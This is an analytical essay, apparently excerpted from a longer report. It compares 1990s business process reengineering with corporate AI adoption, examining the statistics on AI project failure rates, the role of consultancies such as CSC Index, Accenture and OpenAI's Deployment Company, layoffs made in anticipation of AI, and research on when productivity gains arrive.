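In August 2025 newspapers and business magazines reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The number came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by MIT NANDA, a project with roots in the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. The project's researchers wrote that 95% of organisations were getting zero return on $30 to 40 billion of investment.

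The MIT researchers gathered their evidence between January and June 2025. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025) lists a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, 52 structured interviews with people from different organisations, and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences.

The 95% figure covers only custom or vendor-sold tools for a particular business task, such as analysing contracts. NANDA found that 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production successfully. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

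So out of every 100 organisations, 40 never evaluated a tool of this kind, 40 evaluated one but never ran a pilot, 15 ran a pilot that fell short of that standard, and five succeeded. The 95% is the sum of the first three groups. The equivalent for the ten invented redesigns would be to add, say, 40 companies that never tried to redesign anything. The share without a successful project would then rise from 70% to 94%, even though the results of the ten projects were the same.

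Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, made this objection and calculated that about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot had succeeded. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, considered even this uncertain, because NANDA's chart doesn't show whether the 5% is a share of all organisations or only of those with pilots. The wording of NANDA's summary favours the first reading, which is Wiblin's. Raynovich also quoted Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who pointed out that a tool could miss NANDA's standard and still produce some return. Werbach wanted NANDA to release its full data or retract the report.

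The one-quarter figure is also uncertain. NANDA described its figures as "directionally accurate" and drew them from individual interviews rather than company records. If they come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin believes, about ten organisations had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. With so few cases, the true success rate among pilots could be below 10% or above 50%.

Wiblin also objected that NANDA had left out the most common and useful form of AI at work, ordinary chatbots. Nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying them, and staff at more than 90% of companies used AI tools for work. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but NANDA's choice makes some sense for a comparison with reengineering. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot has adopted AI, but a contract tool that the legal department depends on comes closer to changing how the work is done.

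The people quoting the failure rate had a remedy to offer, as with Bain's 70%. NANDA concluded that most business AI tools fail because they don't learn or remember, and recommended agents that do. According to Wiblin, its four authors all work on AI agents, two as academics, one at Microsoft and one at a startup. Raynovich's reply is also biased, as he admitted. He cited more than 130 published case studies in which companies reported gains from AI, and companies rarely publish their failures.

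The 95% claim spread anyway. The University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace* lists research on AI and productivity that is "ideally peer-reviewed and published", and it includes NANDA's report and repeats its 95% claim unchanged.

One of NANDA's less famous results may hold up longer than its better-known ones. When its researchers asked why pilots stalled, the most common barrier was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools, ahead of the quality of the AI models. Today's models are much better than the ones in those pilots, which dated from 2025 or earlier, but a better model doesn't make that unwillingness disappear. Grover and colleagues found much the same obstacle thirty years earlier.

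Romero (2025) notes in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* that ten weeks after the NANDA headlines, Wharton published a survey in which 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Both numbers could be right, because Wharton counted any positive return, a much lower standard than a marked and sustained one, and did not look only at custom tools.

*State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a report by the advisory firm ISG, offers a measure closer to Hammer and Champy's. It found that 31% of companies' priority AI projects were in full production, double the previous year's share, but only one initiative in four was achieving the return on growth that the company had expected. By the 1993 definition, that is a failure rate of 75%, slightly above the top of Hammer and Champy's range. The comparison is loose, because companies set their own expectations and some of the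 initiatives were probably too recent to have paid off. Still, the figures suggest that AI projects miss their targets about as often as reengineering projects did.

The 80% figure that people attribute to RAND, the American research institute, has even less evidence behind it. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry, 2024) repeats other people's estimates when it says that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information technology projects. RAND's own research consisted of interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about the reasons for failure, and it included no count of projects. The leading reason they gave was that managers misunderstood, or failed to explain, the problem they wanted AI to solve. Technical specialists are a reasonable group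 to ask about causes, even if they may be inclined to blame managers, but these interviews can't establish a failure rate.

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It supported the prediction with a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees that asked about investment, not cancellations. In the poll, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested cautiously. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents really did, which means that some of the cancelled projects may never have involved an agent. The forecast period has a year left to run, so nobody can check the prediction yet.

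Even if Gartner turns out to be right, a cancelled project has not necessarily failed. A company that drops an agent after a three-month trial and starts again with a better design would count toward Gartner's 40%, while doing roughly what CIGNA did.

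## Did consultants speed up the change or only the talk about it?

Consultants did much to spread the idea of reengineering and helped companies design new processes quickly, but it is much less clear whether they shortened the years of work that followed. They usually got paid whether or not the client finished that work, and most consultants selling AI projects in 2026 still do.

### From case studies to contracts

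The Index Group's ideas came partly from research. Thomas Davenport directed its research from 1983 to 1988, according to his CV at the Darden School of Business. According to *Thomas H. Davenport* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he and his colleagues interviewed 100 companies about how information technology could improve processes that cross departments. Consultants could sell what they learned from cases like these because few managers knew how other companies had solved the same problem.

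Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), whose main customer was the US government, bought the firm and renamed it CSC Index. According to INPUT's *CSC Index* (1994), CSC's total revenue rose from $1.3 billion in 1989 to $2.5 billion in 1993. The federal share fell from 70% to less than half, so commercial revenue must have at least tripled, from about $0.4 billion to more than $1.25 billion. INPUT credited reengineering, the systems work that went with it, and outsourcing. CSC also bought several companies in those years, so some of the growth came from acquisitions.

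Advice brought in little of CSC's revenue directly. In INPUT's pyramid of CSC's units, the group that ran clients' computer systems had the highest revenue and the least influence over customers, while CSC Index was in the layer with the lowest revenue and the most influence. Index's consultants worked with clients' most senior executives, and the rest of CSC could then sell larger services to those clients.

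The larger sale, outsourcing, could come early. *BPR Relationship with SI & Outsourcing*, a set of slides by INPUT's Haddow (1994), places the client's outsourcing decision 6 to 18 months into a project of two to three years. Pacific Bell had a pilot in only one of its seven regions after 18 months. According to Haddow, companies also slowed, paused, redesigned or cancelled systems projects that were already under way when reengineering began. A redesign could therefore delay new technology in the short run.

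One often repeated figure makes the consulting business look far bigger than this. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *The reengineering is coming*, reengineering was a "$51 billion consulting industry" by 1995. That would be about 20 times the total 1993 revenue of CSC, one of the best-known sellers. The figure would make more sense as a total for everything companies spent on redesign, including computers, software and outsourcing, and it is unsafe as a measure of what they paid for advice. The same passage repeats the 70% failure rate as an established fact.

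### How a management fashion works

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) offers a theory of how ideas like reengineering rise and fall. It defines a management fashion as a "relatively transitory collective belief" that a particular technique is at the forefront of progress. Consultants, management gurus, the business press and business schools spread the belief. They try to work out what managers want, choose a technique that seems to provide it, write a persuasive case for it and publicise it before their rivals do.

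Managers have reason to go along because shareholders, employees and others expect them to run the company efficiently and keep adopting better methods. It is often hard to tell which methods work, so a manager can meet these expectations by using one that everybody currently believes in. The belief can't last long, because managers who kept using the same methods would not seem to be making progress.

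Abrahamson's example was quality circles, meetings in which workers discuss how to improve quality. The number of articles about them multiplied in the early 1980s, began to fall after 1983, and was back to its earlier level by 1986. By one estimate, 90% of the Fortune 500 had adopted them in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987.

A rise and fall like this doesn't prove that a technique was a fashion because, as Abrahamson pointed out, managers might also drop it when the problem it addressed has gone away. For reengineering, though, there is direct evidence of how the sellers behaved. *Hitch‐hiking on a hype* (Benders, van den Berg and van Bijsterveld, 1998) found that Dutch consultants used the label for commercial reasons. Together with their clients, the consultants dropped parts of the original concept, added ideas from elsewhere,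 and still called the result a reengineering project.

Some companies did the same with their own programmes. *The Reengineering Revolution* (Thommesen, 2000), a review of a collection of critical essays, describes a case study in which reengineering built on an earlier quality programme. Quality programmes had often lost momentum or needed a new "vision". A company that renamed its quality programme would have started answering yes to the reengineering surveys without changing anything else.

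The label then went out of fashion while much of the work was unfinished. In a 1995 citation analysis in the collection, Jones and Thwaites found that the literature on reengineering had grown slowly, then quickly, and then declined. In Bain's surveys, companies' use of reengineering peaked that year, so writers may have lost interest before managers did. The evidence is thin, since an analysis made in 1995 could have caught only the start of a decline.

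Reengineering's founders were also backing away from it. Beginning in 1995, Hammer, Davenport and Champy, then president of CSC Index, all apologised publicly, according to strategy+business. Pacific Bell had launched its 80 further changes only two years earlier. Consultants soon offered a replacement. An article in strategy+business, which the consultancy Booz published, said classic reengineering had "run its course" and recommended "re-engineering for growth".

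Companies could also reorganise without calling it reengineering. In the 1980s, before Hammer published anything on the subject, the large British supermarkets cut their stock and began to reorder from selected suppliers as customers took goods off the shelves. According to Thommesen, Frances and Garnsey consider this a true case of reengineering. A survey that asked about reengineering by name could have missed it.

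### What consultants carried between companies

Abrahamson argued that managers also adopt new techniques to cope with real changes in technology and the economy, and that a fashion can help them learn. Some readers took offence at his article and others congratulated him for exposing consultants. In a reply, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson (1996) complained that both groups had missed this point.

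The usual defence of consultants is that they know what other companies have tried. *Innovation Capabilities in the Information Economy*, a research abstract on IT projects, notes that people often see them as "knowledge brokers" who collect solutions from different suppliers and industries. This describes their reputation rather than measuring their contribution, but there are signs that knowledge did travel. After Index, Davenport worked at Harvard Business School, at McKinsey and then at Ernst & Young, where he was a partner and again directed research. By 1994 vendors named Ernst & Young among the leading reengineering firms.

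In Pacific Bell's first project, CSC Index's consultants may well have brought the idea of a case manager, which would help explain why the design took so little time. But they couldn't supply the consent the project needed from the unions and seven regional managers, and getting it took far longer.

None of these studies compares similar companies with and without consultants, so the size of the effect is unknown. Judging from the record, I think consultants got many companies to start sooner, and perhaps to start better, but did much less to help them finish.

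### The AI consulting market in 2026

When Haddow surveyed clients and vendors about reengineering firms in 1994, both groups named Andersen Consulting most often. Andersen Consulting, now Accenture, reports more about its AI business than most of its rivals. According to *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026), the company's revenue rose $4.5 billion to $74.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in August 2026, and more than 400 clients began their first "advanced AI" project with it.

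Accenture's new contracts for generative AI rose from $300 million in 2023 to $5.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). Analysts expected them to reach $9.3 billion in 2026, but expected Accenture's new contracts of all kinds to grow by only about 5%, to $84.8 billion. On those forecasts, AI contracts would grow by $3.4 billion and the total by about $4 billion, so other contracts would hardly grow. Clients may have been buying AI projects instead of other projects, or Accenture may have been applying the AI label to work it would have sold anyway.

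By October 2026 the distinction between AI work and Accenture's other work had lost most of its meaning. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, said, "AI is now embedded across all of our work." *AI替代咨询师，为什么埃森哲收入还在涨？* ("If AI Replaces Consultants, Why Is Accenture Still Growing?"; 王, 2026), a Chinese business report, likewise found that AI was becoming part of the digital projects Accenture already sold rather than a separate business.

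New job titles include "forward deployed engineers", whom AI companies send to work inside a client's business, and Accenture's "reinvention deployed engineers", who are supposed to take responsibility for the client's results. In the Japanese blog post *コンサルティング会社のAIへの対応は*, 田熊 (2026), a former Accenture consultant, describes the role as ordinary consulting with AI added, because he and his colleagues had always worked on clients' premises and proposed new uses of technology.

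As at CSC, much of Accenture's revenue comes from running clients' systems and processes. This managed services revenue rose from $27.5 billion in fiscal 2022 to $37.3 billion in fiscal 2026, overtaking consulting revenue, which rose from about $34.1 billion to $36.9 billion. But in June 2026 *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) reported weaker new contracts than analysts had expected, particularly in managed services. The research firm ISG found that the value of managed services contracts in the United States fell by 12% in the second quarter, and concluded that AI was eroding work that depends on labour.

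### Six people for thirty

IBM makes the boldest claim about how much labour AI can save. In *A New Way to Make AI Actually Work in the Real World*, Ali (2026), who heads IBM Consulting, announced teams in which a few senior people direct AI agents that write, test and document code. He wrote that a team of six could do the work of 30. He named four clients that use such teams but didn't connect the figure to any of them, describe the work or explain how IBM had measured it. By October, 王 was describing the claim as a case that IBM had disclosed.

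IBM Consulting's revenue grew by only 1% in the second quarter of 2026, but IBM launched the teams halfway through that quarter, so this doesn't show that Ali is wrong. Even if he is right, the saving is in labour, mostly in building software, so a client's reorganisation wouldn't necessarily take a fifth of the time.

Savings of this kind can reduce revenue for firms that charge by the hour. 王 gives the example of a project that needs 100 engineers for a year and costs 10 million yuan. If AI cuts the team to 70, a firm that bills for time collects about 7 million, while a firm with a fixed-price contract still collects 10 million. *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (The Irish Times, August 2026) reported that companies were demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms.

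More than 65% of Accenture's new contracts in fiscal 2026 had a fixed price. A fixed price rewards a consultant for delivering the agreed system quickly, but the client can pay in full and still leave its departments, jobs and approvals as they were. Payment by results would give the consultant a stake in the reorganisation itself, and it is still rare. 李 (2026), in *方法论没有死，价格死了* ("The Method Isn't Dead, Its Price Is"), collects the evidence:

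- Payment by results brings in an average of 3% of professional services revenue, and more than half of firms earn nothing from it, according to the industry association TSIA.
- In a mid-2026 survey by HFS Research, 76% of corporate buyers were open to such contracts, but only 5% had signed one.
- Fewer than 10% of the firms TSIA asked record how a client is performing before a project starts.

The last figure helps explain the other two, because nobody can pay for an improvement without knowing the starting point. Reengineering had the same problem. Three of Pacific Bell's five pilot regions had no earlier error rates to compare with their results.

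### When the maker of the technology sells the redesign

In May 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which sends engineers to redesign clients' work around AI (OpenAI, 2026). It started with more than $4 billion from OpenAI and 19 partners, and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a London consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. OpenAI owns a majority and controls the company. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey are among the investors, although the new company may compete with them.

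The same month, Anthropic announced a similar venture, aimed at midsize companies, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own* reports that the total commitment is about $1.5 billion and that Goldman Sachs is backing both ventures. Ward-Brennan (2026) reported in *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic’s new AI venture* that Anthropic's plans for a European consultancy with the investment firm Hg became public in October.

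CSC used Index's advice to win larger contracts, and OpenAI is trying something similar. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* (2026), the size of the funding suggests that OpenAI expects the new company to lose money in its early years. OpenAI is betting that the company will more than recover the cost by winning customers for its models, though The Next Web expects some investors to doubt this. OpenAI's advice is tied more closely to one product than Index's was. Its engineers will connect OpenAI's models to a client's data and processes, and they can design for models that haven't come out yet. That could save a client from building something that soon becomes obsolete, but it could also make it expensive to switch to another supplier.

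An adviser's financial interests may also affect which redesigns a client hears about. Ford made its biggest gain when it stopped using invoices. That change needed a shared database but would not have needed an AI model. An adviser who profits when clients use more AI has less reason to suggest a redesign like that. Consultancies that work with many suppliers say they are more neutral, but they have interests too. More than 60% of Accenture's revenue involves its ten largest technology partners.

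The investors could make a bigger difference than the engineers. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, many of which presumably belong to private equity firms. Pacific Bell's head office let its regions decide for themselves, but a private equity owner can replace a chief executive who refuses to reorganise. That threat can settle arguments among managers, though it won't train anyone or win over a union.

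### Are skilled installers the bottleneck?

The Next Web argues that integration, security reviews and the slow redesign of processes now hold companies back, rather than the quality of AI models. If so, the number of people who can do that work matters a great deal. If a team of six, the size IBM uses, spent a year with each client, the Deployment Company's first 150 people could serve 25 clients a year and would need 80 years to complete one project at each of 2,000 businesses. Analysts expect the company to have 2,000 to 4,000 engineers within three years. With 4,000, the same work would take about three years.

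Accenture, Deloitte, IBM Consulting and Cognizant together employ hundreds of thousands of IT consultants. Yet Accenture plans to hire more slowly in 2027, and McKinsey has cut its staff from about 45,000 to 40,000, which suggests that consultants in general are not scarce. The shortage is more likely to be of people who understand both AI agents and a particular industry, and Channel Dive reports that the big technology companies are depleting the supply of AI talent.

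Ali thinks the underlying problems are scattered data, complicated systems and the need for controls, rather than talent, and that no single engineer can fix them. IBM sells teams as an alternative to hiring such engineers, so his view is unsurprising, but Pacific Bell's experience partly supports it. More programmers might have finished its software sooner, but they could not have settled the union negotiations that led some regions to put off the new jobs.

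## What happened to workers, and is it happening again?

In January 1994 Pacific Bell announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs, about one in five, over four years. Davenport, who was working with the company around that time, later told strategy+business that it was "nowhere near the point" at which it could tell from its new designs how many people the work would need. If he was right, Pacific Bell chose the number of cuts before it knew whether the new designs would save that much work.

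The dates support him. The Centrex rollout was still unfinished when the company made its announcement. The company had only just launched its 80 further changes, most of them at least as large as the Centrex project, according to Stoddard and colleagues. Nobody could yet have calculated how many jobs those changes would eliminate.

However, many of the cuts didn't depend on new designs. The Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Bell Plans to Close Its 2 Divisions in Anaheim* (1994) described a restructuring meant to save about $1 billion by the end of 1997, partly by merging 40 network and service centres into nine, which a company can do without changing how anyone works. Pacific Bell had also been shrinking for a decade, from 95,700 employees in 1983 to about 51,000, though the break-up of the Bell telephone system in 1984 probably explains part of that. The Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Bell to Cut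 600 Managers by End of Year* reported that by September 1992, when one region had a Centrex pilot, 4,300 of Pacific Bell's 18,000 managers had already retired under an earlier programme. The company would probably have made some of the cuts it called reengineering anyway.

Some of the work still needed doing after the layoffs. In 1996 a group of laid-off managers sued Pacific Bell, alleging that it had told them their jobs were disappearing while it created identical ones for contract staff without benefits. The company called the suit baseless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-PacBell Managers File Suit* (1996). The Los Angeles Times' *New O.C. PacBell Center to Help Customers Switch* reports that the company later opened a centre in Anaheim to handle customers who were switching to its rivals, and filled most of the jobs there with people it had laid off or staff who transferred.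 This was a new kind of work, so it doesn't prove that the earlier cuts went too deep. Better evidence is a contract that the workers' union, the CWA, negotiated after Pacific Bell had changed owners. It limited forced overtime and promised more hiring, to relieve staff strained by years of downsizing and a fast-growing telephone business.

GTE, another telephone company, began a three-year reengineering programme in the same month as Pacific Bell's announcement. It planned from the start to cut 17,000 positions and expected to eliminate about 12,000 of them by the end of 1995, according to a GTE announcement published by its successor, Verizon. GTE may have done much of the design work before the launch, so the early figure wasn't necessarily a guess.

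### How reengineering came to mean layoffs

Davenport publicly expressed his regret in 1995 in "The Fad That Forgot People", an essay in the first issue of the business magazine Fast Company. He complained that reengineering had treated employees as interchangeable parts. He also cited CSC Index's 1994 survey, in which 73% of companies said they were using reengineering to eliminate jobs, on average 21% of them. According to strategy+business, senior executives wanted results, and staff cuts were the easiest to measure.

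Hammer and Champy blamed companies for misusing reengineering. In the Los Angeles Times article *American Executives Come to Grips With the Down Side of Downsizing*, Hammer said that many companies were getting rid of people but "they aren't eliminating work". Champy, in *People and Process*, recalled an executive who admitted that his company didn't know how to do real reengineering and had simply downsized large departments, expecting the remaining staff to figure out how to get the work done.

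Hammer bore some responsibility for what happened to workers. Strassmann's *The Hocus-Pocus of Reengineering* (June 1994) collected his public statements, including a description of reengineering as "taking an axe and a machine gun to your existing organization". Strassmann was promoting a gentler alternative, but the quotations are real.

Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, added that the model cases in Hammer and Champy's book contain plenty of downsizing. One was Bell Atlantic's process for connecting customers to their chosen long-distance carrier. The company planned to hand the work first to a team, then to a single employee with better software, and finally to the customers themselves, and it expected labour costs to fall by 93%. Here the job losses followed step by step from the design, a link that Davenport found missing at Pacific Bell.

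A redesign doesn't have to remove many jobs. IBM Credit, which financed purchases of IBM's products, replaced a chain of specialist departments with one employee per application, supported by software. In Hammer and Champy's account, the company's headcount fell only slightly because it handled about a hundred times as many deals, though The New York Review of Books used the case in 1996 to show how reengineering displaced clerks and middle managers.

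### Two statistics about 1993

Accounts of reengineering often cite two figures, both published in a Lean Enterprise Institute article, to show that it caused mass layoffs. According to the article, large American firms announced roughly 600,000 layoffs in 1993, 25% more than in 1992, and 18 of the 25 biggest downsizings were at companies pursuing reengineering. The article gives no source for either figure.

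The 600,000 almost certainly comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new jobs. It counted 615,186 announced cuts in 1993, according to CNN Money's *1998 record year for layoffs* (1999). That is about half of one percent of American payroll jobs at the time. The count covers only announcements of mass layoffs. PLANSPONSOR's *Job Cuts at Record Highs in 2001* (2001) explains that it excludes early retirements and jobs that companies leave unfilled. It would therefore have missed the 4,300 managers who retired from Pacific Bell. The same article says the count began in 1993. If that is right, the 25% rise must come from another source.

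Companies can also lay off fewer workers than they announce. When AT&T announced 40,000 layoffs in 1996, its shares rose $2.62 overnight. A month later, public opinion had turned against the company and its shares began to fall. AT&T then said it would try to find other jobs for 6,000 of the workers, according to Mother Jones' *The Wages of Downsizing (cont’d)* (1996).

The count also doesn't separate job cuts by cause. IBM's 60,000 cuts in July 1993 equal nearly a tenth of the year's total, and Fortune (2015) traces them to the decline of IBM's mainframes. Yet IBM would qualify as a reengineering company because of IBM Credit.

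The origin of the "18 of 25" figure is unclear, and even if it is accurate, it is weak evidence. In 1994 surveys, 69% to 83% of large companies said they were reengineering, so a random 25 would have included about 17 to 21 of them.

### What economists found

*Downsizing in America* (2003), by the economists William Baumol, Alan Blinder and Edward Wolff, is the fullest study of the period. It found that nearly half of the large firms that announced major layoffs had expanded their workforce by more than 10% within two or three years. Shrinking firms outnumbered growing ones only in manufacturing. Over the long run, technological change was the main trigger for downsizing, as firms replaced less skilled workers with people better prepared for the new equipment. Downsizing raised profits, largely by holding down pay, but did not raise productivity.

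Earlier research had already cast doubt on the link between cutting jobs and productivity. A study for the Census Bureau of 140,000 factories in the 1980s, described in the Los Angeles Times, found that 55% of productivity gains came from plants where the workforce fell and 45% from plants where it grew. Pay did lag, as Baumol and his colleagues later found at the firms they studied. An essay in The New York Review of Books reported that output per employee rose by 10.3% between 1990 and 1995, while the real hourly wages of rank-and-file workers did not change. It partly blamed reengineering but acknowledged that nobody had measured what share of the workforce reengineering had affected.

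Economists have better evidence on who lost out. In *Skill-Biased Organizational Change?* (2001), Eve Caroli and John Van Reenen studied British and French workplaces that had removed layers of management, passed decisions down or widened people's jobs. Unskilled workers made up a smaller share of the staff afterwards, and productivity gains were larger where staff were already more skilled. This fits what happened at Ford, where the new process demanded more of the clerks on the receiving dock.

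Middle managers were the other group at risk. According to the National Academies, downsizing had once meant factory layoffs, but it became a way to cut overheads and fell mainly on white-collar staff. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf found in *The Flattening Firm* (2006) that large American companies had about a quarter fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads in 1999 than in 1986. The managers who lost those posts often struggled. According to CNN Money (1996), a laid-off 55-year-old was the person least likely to find a job close to his old one. One reason, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago wrote in *The impact of technology on displacement*, is that long-serving employees build up skills that are valuable to their own firm but that other employers may not pay for.

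Meanwhile the economy as a whole was adding jobs quickly, and American payrolls grew by about 20 million between 1993 and 2000. Challenger counted a record 677,795 announced job cuts in 1998, during what Workforce magazine called a booming economy with massive hiring. Reengineering's headlines were a poor guide to total employment. Not all jobs were equally secure, though. By 1997 about 20% of employees held temporary, part-time or contract jobs, according to Jacoby (1999).

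### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

Suppose the pump maker in the earlier example has 20 clerks who pay its suppliers, and an AI agent could eventually take over the work of 12 of them. The firm could first rebuild the process around the agent, and then move or lay off the clerks who have nothing left to do. It could lay off 12 clerks now and hope the agent will be ready soon. Or it could leave posts empty as people resign. The firm would end up with eight clerks in each case, so employment statistics alone can't show which course it took.

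Davenport has again studied whether companies are cutting jobs before they redesign work. He and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025 for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026). Of those executives, 21% said their organisation had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 39% said it had made smaller ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they were already using. Executives may not know exactly why each job was cut, but the gap between 21% and 2% is too wide for that to explain.

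Some cuts have even less to do with AI. Critics call it AI washing when companies blame AI for job cuts but AI has not taken over the work. In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as technological progress because that sounds better to investors than weak demand or past overhiring. Employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million cuts that Challenger counted in 2025, or less than 5%. The true share was smaller if some of those were AI washing, but the count misses companies that cut jobs because of AI and gave another reason. The share may also have risen since.

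Amazon shows how hard it is to tell whether a particular round of layoffs was due to AI. When it cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, its message to staff emphasized how much AI was changing business. Days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were about culture and not really about AI, at least for now.

Some companies have had to take people back. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would eliminate 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff union objected that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the decision. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, began recruiting human agents again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality. Two well-publicised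 reversals don't show how common rehiring is, but they resemble what the laid-off Pacific Bell managers alleged, that the company still needed the employees it had cut.

### People who were never hired

Companies may be shrinking their white-collar workforce more by not hiring than by laying people off. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Their report attributes the gap to people whom companies never hired, and points to AI as a possible cause. Axios reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

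The estimate of 1.5 million jobs never created assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing on its earlier trend. If growth was going to slow anyway, the gap is smaller. Heavy hiring in 2021 and 2022, and the sharp rise in interest rates that followed, could have caused such a slowdown.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that from late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The paper compared workers within the same firm, so a company's general troubles can't explain the result, but a slump that hit junior programmers in particular could.

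In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum found a similar pattern at American firms that had begun recruiting people to bring generative AI into their operations. Junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mostly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

Danish data point the other way. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, teaching and software development. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about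 3% of their working time.

The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because an average over all workers can hide a fall among the youngest. The Danish records also end in 2024, before agents could do much office work on their own. But the American decline is hard to attribute to reorganisation, because it began in late 2022, when almost no firm had redesigned a process around generative AI. If AI caused the early part of the decline, it was because existing staff got more done with chatbots or because managers expected to need fewer juniors.

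### What the cuts do to the next redesign

Cutting jobs first makes a later redesign harder. If the pump maker lays off 12 of its 20 clerks before its process changes, the other eight have to do all the work by the old method and have no time to help design a new one. The firm also loses some of the clerks who knew why one supplier always bills twice, and it won't learn about the double billing until the agent has paid both bills.

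The firm may also lose the employees it most needs for a redesign, because they are often the ones who can most easily find work elsewhere. Strassmann warned that combining mass dismissals with voluntary buyouts drives these employees out.

Even a completed redesign can discard something valuable. Pruijt describes how UPS reengineered its delivery rounds to make them faster and supervised its drivers more closely, then found that customers cared more about talking to the drivers than about prompt delivery. The drivers also told customers about UPS's other services. UPS hired more drivers, gave them more time and reduced the supervision.

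According to Pruijt, reengineering's association with layoffs lowered trust at work and so made every later attempt to change a process harder. Staff had good reason to fear another round. In a 1994 American Management Association survey, reported in The Scientist's *Downsizing Is A Routine Occurrence In Today's Competitive Marketplace*, two thirds of the firms that cut jobs in one year cut again the next. Pruijt quotes a middle manager at a drug company who compared himself to a turkey that had survived Thanksgiving: "It's nice I survived, but Christmas is coming." Peter Scott-Morgan, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, told the Los Angeles Times that when executives force a restructuring through, resistance becomes hidden and turns into sabotage.

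Redesigning first doesn't remove the fear. In the Pitney Bowes survey reported in PM Network, many managers said that staff at reengineered companies worried more about their jobs. But redesigning first lets a company tell people truthfully which jobs will remain and what skills they will need, and then retrain those who want to stay.

Leaving posts empty causes the least conflict, because nobody loses a job and a union has little to fight, but it is slow. If one clerk in ten leaves each year, the pump maker needs almost nine years to get from 20 clerks to eight. By then every remaining clerk will have been there at least that long, and the firm will have trained nobody to replace them or to check the agent's work.

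## When did the gains arrive, and for which firms?

Computers raised productivity in the reengineering years, but slowly, and mostly in firms that also changed how people worked. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared growth in computer stock with growth in productivity at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as any other investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. An earlier version covering 600 firms, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, put the multiple at two to five.

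A computer from 1987 was obsolete by 1994, so the machine can't explain the rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that firms spent those years on complementary investment, meaning the training, new processes and new roles that a technology needs to yield much. Accountants record most of that spending as ordinary running costs, so the computers alone appear to have produced its benefits. The fivefold figure is the return on a computer plus everything a firm did to make use of it.

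Part of the rise may be a statistical artefact. Estimates of a firm's computer stock contain errors, which can hide the small changes of one year but matter less over seven years.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that computers, reorganised work, and new products and services were each worth more to a firm that had the others. The 1999 working paper describes the reorganised work as broader jobs for line workers, more decentralised decisions and more self-managing teams, which is close to what Mutual Benefit Life did with its case managers. Firms that made these changes also employed more skilled people.

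In an earlier article, *Beyond the Productivity Paradox* (1998), Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that firms combining heavy computer investment with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought the computers but kept the old way of working could end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

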